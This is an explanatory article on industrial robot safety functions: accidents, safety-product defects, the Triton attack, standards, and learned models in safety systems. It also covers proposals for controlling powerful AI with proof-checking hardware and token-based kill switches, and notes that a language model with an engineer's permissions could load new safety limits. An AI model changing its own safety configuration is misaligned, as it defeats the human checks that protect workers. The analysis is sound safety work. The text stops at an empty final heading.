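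Accident records also can't show how many injuries safety functions prevented. When a light curtain stops a robot arm in time, production pauses briefly and no one files an accident report. The Universal Robots article makes a similar point about injuries that robots prevent by taking over dangerous or repetitive work.

Even basic counts of robot accidents are unreliable. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, from NIOSH, the US government's institute for workplace safety research, notes that injury records have no standard code for robots. Researchers therefore have to search by keyword, and Layne believes that his search missed some deaths. Keyword searches can also return irrelevant cases. The results for "robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* include an employee who died of natural causes.

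*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 robot accidents in Korea from 2009 to 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* gives 355 as the total number of casualties from 2011 to 2020, including 29 deaths. The repeated number may be a coincidence, but it looks more like a mix-up.

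### A death between two zones

Investigations of single accidents give much more detail about the safety equipment. Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at a Michigan plant that made trailer hitches for pickup trucks, died on July 7, 2015. *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd* (2021), an opinion of the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan, describes the accident based on testimony and the state safety agency's report.

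The assembly line had six enclosed zones with retractable walls between them. During production the walls were partly lowered so that robots could pass parts across. To enter a zone, a worker pressed a button at its door and waited for a green light. The robots in that zone stopped, and the walls rose to keep robots in neighboring zones from reaching in. The worker then had to put a lock on the open door.

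Nobody saw the accident, but the two sides in the lawsuit agreed on the likeliest sequence:

1. The robot in zone 150 reached over the lowered wall into zone 140 to pick up a welded hitch. The hitch was out of line, and the robot stopped with its arm across the wall.
2. Holbrook entered zone 150 through its door, which shut that zone down. The wall to zone 140 couldn't rise because the arm was in the way.
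3. She needed to be in zone 140 to guide the arm free with a hand-held control panel. The procedure was to go out and enter through zone 140's own door. She climbed over the lowered wall instead.
4. Nobody had opened zone 140's door, so that zone still had power. The wall on its far side, toward zone 130, also stayed down.
5. After she moved the arm away, sensors in zone 140 apparently registered an empty fixture. A part that shifted by 4 millimeters was enough to cause this.
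6. A robot from zone 130 reached in with a new hitch and crushed her head against the one already there.

According to this account, no part of the safety equipment failed. Opening a door stopped the zone behind it, as the programmers had intended. But the system could not detect a person who entered by another route, so a lower PFH for the door switches or the drives would have made no difference.

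Within hours of the accident, the line had a new program that shut down all the zones involved whenever anyone opened a door to one of them. The change needed no new hardware, but it stops more of the line each time someone clears a jam, which is probably why the original program shut down one zone at a time.

Prodomax, the integrator, argued that it couldn't have foreseen such a misuse. The judge disagreed because Prodomax's engineering manager had testified that the lowered walls were meant to keep people from crossing. The wall stood only 94 centimeters above a platform in front of it. The judge let the product liability claims go ahead without deciding whether the line was defective. Food Manufacturing's *Widower Sues Equipment Manufacturers* reports that regulators had fined the plant $7,000 for not using lockout.

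### Sensors that mistake a person for a product

Holbrook's death began with a false reading from a production sensor, and other deaths have begun in a similar way. *Machine Operator Crushed by Robotic Platform* (Nebraska Department of Labor, 1999) describes the death of a 23-year-old at a meat packing plant who was watching a technician repair a conveyor. Apparently to see better, he stepped onto a second conveyor, and his foot broke a light beam that normally detected boxes. A robotic platform weighing about 136 kilograms came down 3 to 5 meters to collect a box and struck his head.

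The technician had switched off the conveyor under repair. The switch for the platform was on the floor below, and nobody had locked it out, although a notice on the conveyor called for lockout. The plant later put a protective grate around the platform. In 2023, a robot in Korea misidentified a worker as a box, lifted him with its gripper and crushed him, according to Asia Business Daily.

An ordinary sensor like the one in Nebraska detects that something has interrupted a beam, and the control software treats it as a box. The European rule against such triggers in setup mode would not have helped, because the system was still in automatic operation.

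### Why people defeat guards

*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts the death in 1981 of Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker who climbed over a robot's safety fence. Unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power, but his colleagues didn't know they could stop it that way.

In 1984 an American die-casting operator died after entering a robot's work area, which had a safety rail with an interlocked gate. According to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, the rail also had openings. Coworkers had seen him enter the area before, although his training had told him not to. NIOSH concluded that his behavior may have been the main cause, but it also recommended better safety systems and supervision.

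Workers also defeat interlocks on other machines. A 2006 study by the German accident insurers estimated that workers permanently or temporarily defeat about 37 percent of the protective devices on metalworking machines. The estimate relies on reports from people in the companies and covers machine tools more than robots. Workers usually defeated the devices to work faster, to see the tool better, or because they couldn't set up or repair the machine with the guard closed.

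Discipline alone is therefore a weak remedy. The meat packing company in Nebraska enforced its lockout rule and dismissed people who ignored it, yet the technician left the platform's power on. A setup mode with Safely Limited Speed (SLS) lets workers legitimately do a job they might otherwise do by taping over a switch. ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks, includes a method for checking whether a machine gives people a reason to defeat them. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 refers to the current ISO 14119 and now also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, the issue on which Prodomax lost its argument.

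### Defects in safety products

Manufacturers sometimes find defects in the safety functions themselves. *Kinetix 6200 and 6500 Safe Speed Control Module Unexpected Motion* (2020), a notice from the American drive and controller maker Rockwell Automation, describes one in two families of servo drives. When a drive received a request for Safe Stop 1 or Safe Stop 2, the motor could move briefly and unexpectedly before the drive reported a fault.

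The problem occurred only if the axis had come to a standstill just before the request, within one cycle of the response time set for overspeed. Rockwell Automation found the problem in testing and stated that it did not affect the product's safety functionality. That may be formally correct if the movement came from the ordinary control and the safety part still worked, but the movement could injure someone with a hand beside the axis.

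The company told users to change the stop category to STO until a correction was available, and to test the change before returning to production. This has almost no drawback on a horizontal axis that has already stopped. A vertical axis would depend on its brake, and according to the notice, the right measures vary with the application.

Rockwell Automation's *Studio 5000 Logix Designer V31 and V32 Safety Routines Will Not Execute* (2020), another notice from the same month, describes a more serious defect. Two versions of the company's programming software could leave some or all of the safety program inactive in GuardLogix 5580 and Compact GuardLogix 5380 safety controllers after an engineer used the options to compact a project and delete stored build data together. Rockwell called it a loss of safety function and told customers to act immediately.

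These controllers are upstream of the drive. The drive's STO circuit would still work, but a controller that isn't running its safety program may never request STO. This was a systematic failure, so a second channel running the same program would not have helped. An acceptance test after the change could have caught it, because the machine would not have stopped when someone opened a guard.

Some gaps in protection are intentional. Rockwell Automation's *Safe Torque Off bypassed* explains a warning on drives that receive their STO request over a network. While the safety controller is in program mode, an engineer can command motion directly, and the drive may then permit torque with STO bypassed. This helps engineers commission a machine before its safety program is finished, but it makes STO depend on the state of another device, unlike an STO input wired to a switch.

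### The Triton attack

In 2017, intruders attacked the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malicious software that became known as Triton. The controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex model, shut down a process when it becomes dangerous. They were separate from the equipment that ran the plant, but engineers could change their programs from a computer on the network, and the intruders gained control of that computer.

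Each controller has a key switch meant to block changes during normal operation, but according to Schneider Electric, it had been left in the programming position. The plant shut down twice, in June and August, before investigators discovered the intrusion. The security company FireEye reported that the controllers had stopped the plant when their redundant processors found a mismatch in program code.

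The self-checks brought the plant to its safe state because the intruders had made a mistake. The comparison between processors is meant to find hardware faults, and it would have detected no difference if the intruders had correctly loaded the same harmful program into every processor.

A safety controller that runs independently of the commanding software can lose that independence when someone changes its program, as Triton showed. In a drive, a network intruder can't override STO that is wired to a plain switch, but could raise the stored limits that SLS and position monitoring enforce. If a programmable safety controller operates the STO input, its program needs protection too.

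### Research on robot security

In 2017 a team from the Polytechnic University of Milan and the security company Trend Micro published *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, a study of an ABB robot. It showed that an intruder in the controller could alter the robot's calibration and motion settings and change the status shown to the operator. A worker may then approach a robot that falsely appears to be switched off. The experiment mainly concerned the ordinary controller, and it supports the case for a separate safety part and for locking out the power instead of trusting a screen.

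In the same year, researchers at the security company IOActive showed that an intruder could change the safety settings of a Universal Robots arm over a network. This finding is more troubling because people work beside such arms without a fence and rely on speed and force limits for protection. If an intruder raised those limits, the arm could hit someone harder without exceeding them.

Both teams worked in laboratories, and neither showed that anyone had been hurt this way. None of the accident studies above lists an attack as a cause either, but their records were not designed to detect one. If an attack made a robot move unexpectedly, it would probably be recorded as a malfunction or an operator's error.

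PFH doesn't count such events, and a second channel may not help, because an intruder can change both at once and choose the moment.

### Cybersecurity in ISO 10218:2025

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 had no cybersecurity requirements. The 2025 revision adds them, but only where security affects the robot's safety. They cover an intruder who could raise a speed limit, for example, but not one who steals production data. Hartmann and colleagues describe protection against unauthorized access to networked robots as one of the main reasons for the revision. Manufacturers must also give users information on cybersecurity, software management and how to validate the settings of safety functions.

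Passwords and checksums already protect safety settings, but an intruder who can replace a setting may be able to replace its checksum too. A signed paper copy, or a physical switch that blocks changes, is harder to alter remotely. The switch doesn't help if it is left in the position that allows changes, as it was in Saudi Arabia.

Security also conflicts with the way engineers certify safety functions. Ordinary computers need frequent updates to fix newly discovered security holes, but on a drive like ABB's, every firmware update means repeating the STO test. At half an hour per test, a factory with 200 drives would need 100 hours of work for each update, which gives owners a reason to postpone updates. A simpler safety part should need fewer of them.

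The EU's new Machinery Regulation will legally require manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption. Machines will also have to record evidence of legitimate and illegitimate changes to that software, which could help investigators distinguish an intrusion from an ordinary malfunction.

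## Artificial intelligence above and inside the safety function

The software that commands a robot may be a learned model, such as a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Certified limits can stay active beneath such a model, as they do beneath an ordinary program, and can still stop the arm if the model makes a mistake. A manufacturer can also put a learned component inside the safety function, such as a network that detects people in camera images and triggers a stop. If that network overlooks someone, it may not trigger the stop.

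### A learned model above the limits

Safely Limited Speed (SLS) needs no information about the model because it only compares the measured speed with a stored limit. Suppose a model sends a new target position every 20 milliseconds, and one target is mistakenly 40 millimeters from the last. The axis would have to move at 2 meters per second to reach it in time. With the same settings as in the earlier example of a runaway axis, the axis stops about 18 millimeters after exceeding the limit, whether the model or a faulty drive caused the excess speed. The braking is more dependable when the model is at fault, because the drive is working properly.

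The distance depends on what the motors can do, so a new model doesn't need a new safety part, but it may need new margins. If the integrator based the margin on an old program that accelerated at 5 m/s², and the model accelerates at 10 m/s², the axis peaks at 450 mm/s instead of 350 mm/s and travels 27 mm. An integrator who plans to use a learned model should therefore calculate the margin from the highest acceleration the motors can produce.

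A model that plans each movement afresh also makes the arm's path harder to predict. An ordinary program usually repeats the same movements, so an integrator can look for places where the arm could trap a hand and measure the force there. The model may bring the arm's elbow close to a post that nobody considered. Space limits can solve much of this problem by confining the arm to a region where the integrator has checked every place where a hand could be trapped.

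The box-packing experiment by Faroni and colleagues is a mild example of a learned component working under a speed limit, because the network only chose the arm's next box. A model that generates the arm's movements has many more ways to reach a limit, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often such a model would trigger a stop.

### How often the model triggers a stop

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, with identical text. It gives an example scheme that sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function. The robot examples in this table are illustrative.

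| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example | May it keep learning in operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A network that detects a person and stops the arm | No |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make decisions automatically | A network that helps to diagnose a sensor | No |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A tool that proposes test cases | No |
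| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model whose movements often trigger a limit | No |
| D | Separated so well that it can't affect the safety function | A model that can send movement commands and nothing else | Yes |

A model that commands a robot may belong at level C, although it seems to fit level D. One of TR 5469's examples of level C is a technique that changes how often the safety system has to act, and a model that commands the robot poorly does this. On a strict reading, such a model should not keep learning while the robot works.

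More frequent stops don't worsen the probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) of an electronic Safe Torque Off (STO) circuit, because PFH includes every dangerous failure regardless of when the circuit is next needed. They do wear mechanical parts, however. If a model makes a vertical axis stop on its brake 10 times a day, the axis reaches in 200 days the 2,000 stops required by the German insurers' test for emergency brakes. If the model broke a limit once an hour, a Category 2 system would need a test every 36 seconds under the usual rule of 100 tests per demand.

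Frequent stops also give people a reason to raise the limit. A model that exceeds the limit in one of every 1,000 movements stops the robot twice in a shift of 2,000 movements. It is better to have ordinary software check the model's commands and correct any that would exceed the certified limit. This software needs no safety rating as long as the certified limit stays active.

Limits can also be too tight. TR 5469 warns that simple limits may make a learned component behave much like the limiter, which removes the benefit of using it. A fixed cap on each command also works poorly for a machine with inertia, which doesn't respond instantly. The supervisor has to work out whether the machine can still stay within its limits given its present state, for example with a control barrier function.

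All this assumes that the model can't change the limits. A language model that writes robot programs may run on an engineer's computer, and if it has the engineer's permissions, it may be able to load a new safety configuration. The safety part would then enforce whatever limit the model had entered. Separate accounts and a physical switch that blocks configuration changes protect against this, just as they do against a human intruder.

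### Harm within the limits

A robot can do damage without breaking any limit on its motion. Suppose an arm moving at 100 mm/s opens its gripper at the wrong moment and drops a 2-kilogram part from a height of 1.5 meters. The part lands with about 29 joules of kinetic energy, roughly 90 times that of a 10-kilogram arm moving at 250 mm/s. SLS doesn't react, because the arm stayed below its speed limit. Motion limits also don't prevent the robot from picking up the wrong chemical or putting a hot part into a bin of paper.

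*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) adds that a safe action may still be unauthorized. An operator may withdraw a robot's permission to continue although nothing has failed and nobody is in danger. Stopping immediately could create a hazard, for example if the arm is pouring a hot liquid. Engineers therefore need to decide in advance how the robot should leave each task. Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing this by withdrawing authorization at random moments and comparing the robot's behavior with the approved plan.

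Random timing is especially useful for a learned model because it may move in a different sequence each time. A safety function can carry out an exit from a task only if someone has defined it in measurable terms, such as "keep the ladle level and lower it to the stand." It can't check a general instruction to act sensibly by comparing a sensor reading with a limit.

### Why engineers want learned detection

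The strongest argument for putting machine learning inside a safety function is that some hazards depend on what an object is. A light beam can't tell a worker's foot from a box, as the death at the Nebraska meat packing plant showed. A network trained on images can try to. It might also recognize a single hand or foot, a capability Sanders and colleagues wanted after studying severe robot injuries in the United States.

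*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organization that follows occupational risks in Europe, lists autonomous anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect humans as examples of AI that affects machine safety.

Better information about people could also let robots work faster. In the earlier example of speed and separation monitoring, a UR10e arm moving at 1 meter per second had to stay 1.48 meters from a person who might be walking toward it at 1.6 meters per second. If the system could rely on an approach speed of no more than 0.5 meters per second, the distance would shrink to about 0.88 meters. The sensor's estimate would have to hold for the next half second too, because a person standing still can start walking.

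According to TR 5469, studies have found that deep neural networks are not very vulnerable to soft errors, hardware faults in which a stored bit flips but the chip isn't damaged. One wrong number among millions often makes little difference to the output. Engineers can test this by changing individual weights, the numbers a network learns in training.

### Why a learned detector is hard to certify

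For a network that detects people, systematic failures are a bigger problem than random hardware faults, and PFH doesn't include them. A designer can specify that a light curtain must detect any object wider than a certain size, and then test it with a rod of that size. Nobody can specify as completely what a person looks like from every angle, in all kinds of clothing, or half hidden behind a pallet, so the training images take the place of the specification. If they include nobody crouching, the network may fail to detect crouching people in every robot cell that uses it.

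A network can also be wrong with high confidence, so checking for low confidence scores may not reveal every mistake. Small changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, which gives an attacker another way to defeat the safety function. Conditions in a factory may also drift from those in the training images, for example when the lighting or work clothes change. A network that keeps learning could adapt, but every adaptation would move it further from the version that engineers tested.

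The amount of testing needed is enormous. PL d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. If every missed person counts as a dangerous failure and people enter a robot's detection zone 10 times an hour, the detector may miss only one entry in 10 million. To show this with 95 percent confidence, engineers would need about 30 million independent test entries without a miss. Successive frames of the same person aren't independent, because whatever hides the person in one frame probably hides them in the next.

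In this example, a detector that finds 99.9 percent of people misses someone every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the permitted rate.

Using two detectors helps if they make different mistakes. TR 5469 suggests separate teams, training data, labeling rules, hardware and types of sensor. If two detectors each miss one person in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, they both miss one person in a million. But if 10 percent of their misses coincide, they both miss about one in 10,000. As with the two channels of an STO circuit, even a small share of failures with a common cause can account for most joint failures, but nobody has a well-tested table for estimating that share in detectors.

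TR 5469 also divides AI technology into three classes:

- Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards.
- Class II technology can't fully meet them, but engineers can identify extra methods that reduce the risk enough.
- Class III technology has no known methods that would do so.

A single neural network may fall into more than one class. Engineers can review the ordinary code that performs its calculations much as they review other software, so that code is in Class I. The deep learning model itself more likely belongs in Class II or III. Machine-learned person detection could therefore still be used, but the manufacturer would have to justify the extra methods for each application.

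A learned camera system is easier to defend if it only slows the robot when it sees someone approaching, and a certified laser scanner still stops the robot if the person comes too close. If the camera misses someone, the only consequence is an abrupt stop. But the distance at which the scanner stops the robot must allow for the robot moving at full speed, so the camera makes operation smoother but doesn't save floor space.

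### The draft amendment to IEC 61800-5-2

The next change to the drive standard, IEC 61800-5-2, is stricter. IEC's national committees had until May 22, 2026, to vote on the draft amendment. According to the catalog summary of the European version, CENELEC's *EN 61800-5-2:2017/prA1:2026*, the amendment explicitly restricts AI and machine learning in a drive's safety functions. The stated reason is that there is no proven framework for ensuring that the safety integrity of such technology is comprehensible. "Restricts" could mean a complete ban or one with exceptions.

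Drive manufacturers would probably lose little from the restriction, because most of a drive's safety functions compare one measurement with one limit, and ordinary code does that reliably. If the restriction also covers diagnostics, it could rule out a possible way to detect an encoder that has come loose from the motor shaft. A drive needs a detailed model to notice this by itself, and a neural network trained on data from the motor might provide one.

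The standard covers only the drive's part of a safety function, so the amendment would not prevent a learned model from commanding the drive. A learned camera system could still request a stop if the rules for sensors allowed it.

The 2016 edition of the standard excludes security from its scope. The draft text in *Amendment 1* (2026), published by the Slovenian standards institute (SIST), deletes that exclusion and adds IEC TS 63074, a specification on security in machine safety systems, to the standard's references. However, the catalog summary describes the amendment as excluding cybersecurity requirements, so the summary's description of the AI clause may be imprecise too.

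CENELEC lists September 21, 2027, as the publication date. Until then, the committees may still change the text.

### The EU's rules on self-evolving safety components

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, permits machine learning in safety functions but requires a third-party conformity assessment. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six higher-risk categories that need this assessment, including safety components that use machine learning to ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour."

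The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving." The term clearly covers a network that keeps learning after installation, but most networks in use stop learning before they leave the factory. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that these networks also count, because their behavior comes from training instead of explicit programming. Intertek sells assessments of such systems, so it benefits from a broad reading.

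Another part of the regulation fits a narrower reading better. As IBF Solutions quotes it, the risk assessment has to cover hazards that, when the machine goes on the market, are foreseeable as an intended evolution of its behavior. A frozen network doesn't evolve after that point. But the risks that worry engineers, such as confident mistakes and gaps in the training data, are just as serious in a frozen network, so there would be little reason for a law aimed at those risks to exempt it.

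The dispute may matter less in practice at first. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of a meeting in April, explains that the regulation's list has two parts. Products in Part A, which includes self-evolving safety components, always need third-party conformity assessment. Manufacturers of Part B products can declare conformity themselves only if they fully apply harmonized standards that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP reported in August that no harmonized standards for AI were yet available under the regulation, so a frozen detector would probably need third-party assessment even if it fell under Part B.

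Those third parties will have little settled guidance. Nemko Digital, which advises companies on AI rules, says that TR 5469 provides information rather than binding requirements, and that a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will build on it. Part 1 will set requirements for AI within safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards organization DIN. Part 3 will contain examples. The comment period on its committee draft closed on April 11, 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. The Commission's guide to the regulation was also still a draft in April, and it will not be binding.

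Citing the missing guidance, industry associations asked the Commission to postpone the third-party assessments for AI until at least 24 months after it had settled the subject in its guide. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposed this. The associations' complaint was reasonable, since a manufacturer can't easily prepare for an assessment whose criteria don't exist. But a postponement would have let manufacturers sell self-evolving safety components without a mandatory outside check when engineers know least about them.

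The associations also wanted more time for the cybersecurity rules, but the European Commission said in April that it foresaw no delay to them. The Commission was prioritizing EN 50742, a new standard on protecting machines' software and data against corruption. The standards organizations aimed to publish it in October 2026.

The detailed requirements for AI will come later than the rest of the Machinery Regulation. Machines with AI safety components would originally have fallen under both that regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must set them out in a further legal act that applies by August 2, 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission that represents workplace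 safety interests in standardization, notes that the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

For up to 18 months, a learned safety component will need to meet the regulation's general safety requirements, but not the detailed ones for AI. In the meantime, manufacturers may use harmonized standards written for the AI Act, where these exist. Older certificates stay valid until they expire, but a product that falls under the new AI requirements needs a supplementary certificate. For this, the assessor examines only the new aspects, so a manufacturer that adds a learned detector to a certified machine doesn't have to certify the entire machine again.

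## Proposals for devices that act only on proven commands

Certified limits beneath a learned model stop the machine after it has started to move too fast or too far. Some AI researchers want devices to act on a command only after checking a mathematical proof that it is safe. The check works even if the source of the proof is untrustworthy, so the command could come from an AI system that nobody understands.

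### Checking a proof before acting

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed this as a way to control artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most tasks. Their main building block is the "provable contract", secure hardware that checks whether an action complies with a formal specification before the action takes place. A formal specification is a rule written in mathematical language. For example, a DNA synthesizer wouldn't run without a proof that its product was safe. The process would go roughly as follows:

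1. People write the specification, with help from AI.
2. An AI system produces a command or a program, along with a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A checker in the device goes through the proof step by step.
4. The device acts only if every step is valid.

These proposals rely on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker only has to confirm that each step follows the rules. One checker for Metamath, a language for writing proofs, is about 300 lines of code. AI may write the program and its proof, but not the checker. The device can also record which programs it has checked to avoid checking them again.

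Some of Tegmark and Omohundro's ideas closely resemble industrial safety functions, though they don't mention them. They suggest AI chips that need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep running, so that a regulator could stop the chips by withholding the tokens. Similarly, a drive with a Safe Torque Off (STO) input can produce torque only while that input receives 24 volts. They also want separate rules for who may change a contract, much as SafeMove restricts who may change a robot's limits.

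Supporters of devices that act only on proven commands argue that safety requires proof. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful hostile AI may find it. The argument is strong for software running on perfect hardware, but real hardware can violate any limit if enough of its parts fail, and no proof can rule that out. Engineers accept a drive because its PFH is low, even though a dangerous failure is still possible.

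### World model, specification and verifier

The following year, the two joined 15 other researchers in a broader proposal that allows for such probabilities. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divide the task into three parts:

- A world model predicts what the AI system's outputs will do.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. It may give a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

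The researchers rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. Handwritten rules for limited properties, such as a maximum speed, are at level 3 on a scale of specifications from 0 to 7. A level 7 specification would cover everything people might want in every situation.

World models can be wrong, and the guarantee has to allow for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each of n steps, a plan that the verifier has proved safe will stay safe with a probability of at least

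(1 − ε)ⁿ

A device that checks a command every 20 milliseconds makes 180,000 checks an hour. PL d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, so ε can be no more than about 5.6 × 10⁻¹². This assumes that every error in the model is dangerous and that no other protection exists.

People are especially hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a model that allows for a set of possible behaviors. Speed and separation monitoring already does this in a simple way by allowing for a person walking toward the robot at up to 1.6 meters per second.

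They also want the system to watch for signs, while it operates, that the world model is wrong. If it finds any, a trustworthy backup should bring the system to a safe state. They point out that simply switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. A walking humanoid has the same problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues mention safety integrity levels and IEC 61508 in a footnote, but only to explain a scale that classifies AI systems by risk. Neither proposal draws on the safety functions in drives, so the comparison that follows is not theirs.

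### One speed limit, enforced in two ways

Take the rule "speed shall not exceed 250 mm/s" and a slide with a mass of about 100 kilograms. A proof-checking device receives a command to push the slide with a force F for the next T = 20 milliseconds. It accepts the command only if

v + (F + D) × T / m ≤ 250 mm/s

Here v is the current speed, m is the smallest mass the slide could have, and D is the largest outside force that could push it forward. If v is 200 mm/s, m is 90 kg and D is 50 N, the device can accept a force of up to 175 N.

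The slide then stays within the limit, provided the model is right. If the slide has just released a 50-kilogram workpiece that the model still includes, the accepted 175 newtons and an outside push of 50 newtons would accelerate the remaining 50 kilograms to 290 mm/s. The slide would exceed the limit even though the proof is valid, because the proof assumes a mass of 100 kilograms.

Safely Limited Speed (SLS) needs neither m nor D because it measures the motion itself. In exchange, it reacts only after a small overshoot.

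| What goes wrong | Proof-checking device | Drive with SLS |
|---|---|---|
| The commanding software asks for 2 meters per second | Rejects the command, so the slide never goes too fast | Stops the slide after an overshoot |
| The slide is lighter than the model assumes | May accept a command that breaks the limit | Stops the slide after an overshoot |
| The motor control accelerates without a command | Has no command to reject | Stops the slide after an overshoot |
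| The encoder comes loose and shows zero speed | Checks commands against the wrong speed | Doesn't react unless another check finds the fault |
| The slide traps a hand at 100 mm/s | Doesn't react | Doesn't react |

Checking commands avoids the overshoot and the interruption to production, but only when the commanding software is at fault. A drive's monitor also covers faults that arise after the command, so it makes sense to add a command check above a certified monitor rather than replace it. ABB's SafeMove Assistant already works above SafeMove in a similar way, though without proofs, by planning movements that stay within the robot's limits.

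Rejecting a command can also be unsafe. A slide moving at 200 mm/s still has to brake or coast, and a hanging load falls if nothing replaces the rejected command. The device therefore needs a fallback action that is safe from its current state, so it still needs a safe state.

### Why a certified drive doesn't judge its commands

IEC 61800-5-2 expressly sets no requirements for "the validity of signals and commands" to the drive, so the drive's safety part doesn't have to determine whether a command makes sense for the machine. The standard also doesn't cover the equipment that the motor moves, except for its interfaces, or the risk analysis of the particular application. If the drive's supplier isn't responsible for that equipment, the designer of the installation has to assess the risk.

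These exclusions let a manufacturer certify one drive for thousands of machines. The manufacturer doesn't need to know whether the motor will turn a roller or lift an engine, because SLS compares speed with a limit in either case. A proof-checking drive couldn't be as general, because m and D depend on the machine. Each machine builder would have to supply a model and show that it was right. A wrong mass in the model would be as dangerous as a wrong tool length in SafeMove.

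### What certification and proof each cover

The two approaches also rest on different evidence. Under IEC 61800-5-2, a manufacturer calculates the PFH, analyzes how parts can fail, and follows a documented development process. Tests cover the safety functions and how well the drive withstands heat, vibration, shock and electromagnetic interference. The manufacturer must also analyze the effects of any design change before making it. The IEC doesn't certify products, so independent bodies assess this evidence.

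Much of that evidence concerns real hardware, but tests can cover only a tiny share of the situations the software might encounter. A proof can cover every situation included in the model. Proofs could therefore help most with software errors, which PFH doesn't include.

A proof doesn't cover vibration or a hot processor unless the model includes them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. In one such attack, Rowhammer, a program accesses a row of memory so often that bits flip in neighboring rows.

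The proof checker is also hardware, and a fault that made it accept every command would be a dangerous failure. The checker would therefore need redundancy, self-tests and its own PFH, even if its 300 lines of code were perfect.

A proof can also be about the monitor instead of the commands. For example, the earlier formula for a runaway axis gives a peak speed of the trip limit plus a × t, where a is the highest acceleration and t is the longest time the drive takes to remove torque. The proof is that the slide is moving at the trip limit when the violation begins, gains at most a × t before the torque disappears, and doesn't speed up after that.

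Even this result depends on four assumptions:

- The speed measurement is correct.
- The acceleration never exceeds a.
- The reaction time never exceeds t.
- Nothing accelerates the slide once the motor has lost torque.

Engineers can check each of these on a real machine. The last one is false for a hanging load.

Formal verification has already contributed to a certified safety function. Täubig, Frese and colleagues (2012), in *Guaranteeing functional safety*, describe software that keeps driverless vehicles and mobile robots from hitting obstacles. It uses the vehicle's speed and turning rate to calculate the area the vehicle would cover while braking. If a laser scanner detects an obstacle there, the vehicle stops.

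The researchers used Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs, to show that the code calculates a large enough area. They assumed that the obstacles stand still and that the vehicle brakes as well as their model predicts from measured stopping distances. The proof doesn't cover worn brakes or a scanner that misses an obstacle. TÜV SÜD certified the software for applications up to SIL 3, with the proof as part of the evidence.

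### The gap between the specification and the world

Critics of the two proposals mostly accept that proofs can be valuable. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that he likes formal verification but that many papers claim too much for it. He maintains a widely used tool for testing software, and he distinguishes four levels at which something can go wrong. Applied to a robot's speed limit, they look like this:

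| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Property that people want | The robot moves slowly enough for a worker to get out of the way |
| Specification | The tool holder moves at no more than 250 mm/s |
| Implementation | Code that compares the measured speed with the limit |
| Reality | The tip of a long tool moves at 375 mm/s |

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) points out that a proof can show that the implementation matches the specification, but not that the specification matches the world. In this example, the tool tip could move 50 percent faster than intended even if the code were provably correct.

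Hatfield-Dodds argues that adding a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers analyzed particular threats directly. He is especially critical of the DNA synthesizer, because biologists don't know what all human DNA does, let alone what every new sequence would do to a person. He also considers large AI models far too big for current tools to verify. This objection matters less for Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, which requires proofs about an AI system's commands or programs rather than the system itself.

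Proponents reply that many useful properties are much easier to specify than "don't harm humans". Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues call such tasks "low-hanging fruit" and add the example of AI hardware that works only in certain places or for a limited time.

Omohundro developed the reply in the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), *Provably Safe AI*, a list of possible projects. He argued that a proof only has to put bounds on what a system will do, not predict it exactly. In the example of the slide, m and D are such bounds.

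The case for devices that act only on proven commands is convincing for speed limits, which depend on one measurable quantity and a few assumptions that engineers can test. It is much less convincing for preventing harm to people, because even when a speed limit is perfectly enforced, harm also depends on what the robot is holding and where the worker's hand is.

Omohundro also acknowledged that an attacker may be able to break the assumptions behind a proof. A mechanical engineer's calculations, for example, rely on the strength of steel beams, and could be wrong if someone interfered with the beams' manufacture. Similarly, an intruder who raised a drive's maximum torque could increase *a* in the formula for the monitor without changing the verified code.

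### A bet on an unpickable lock

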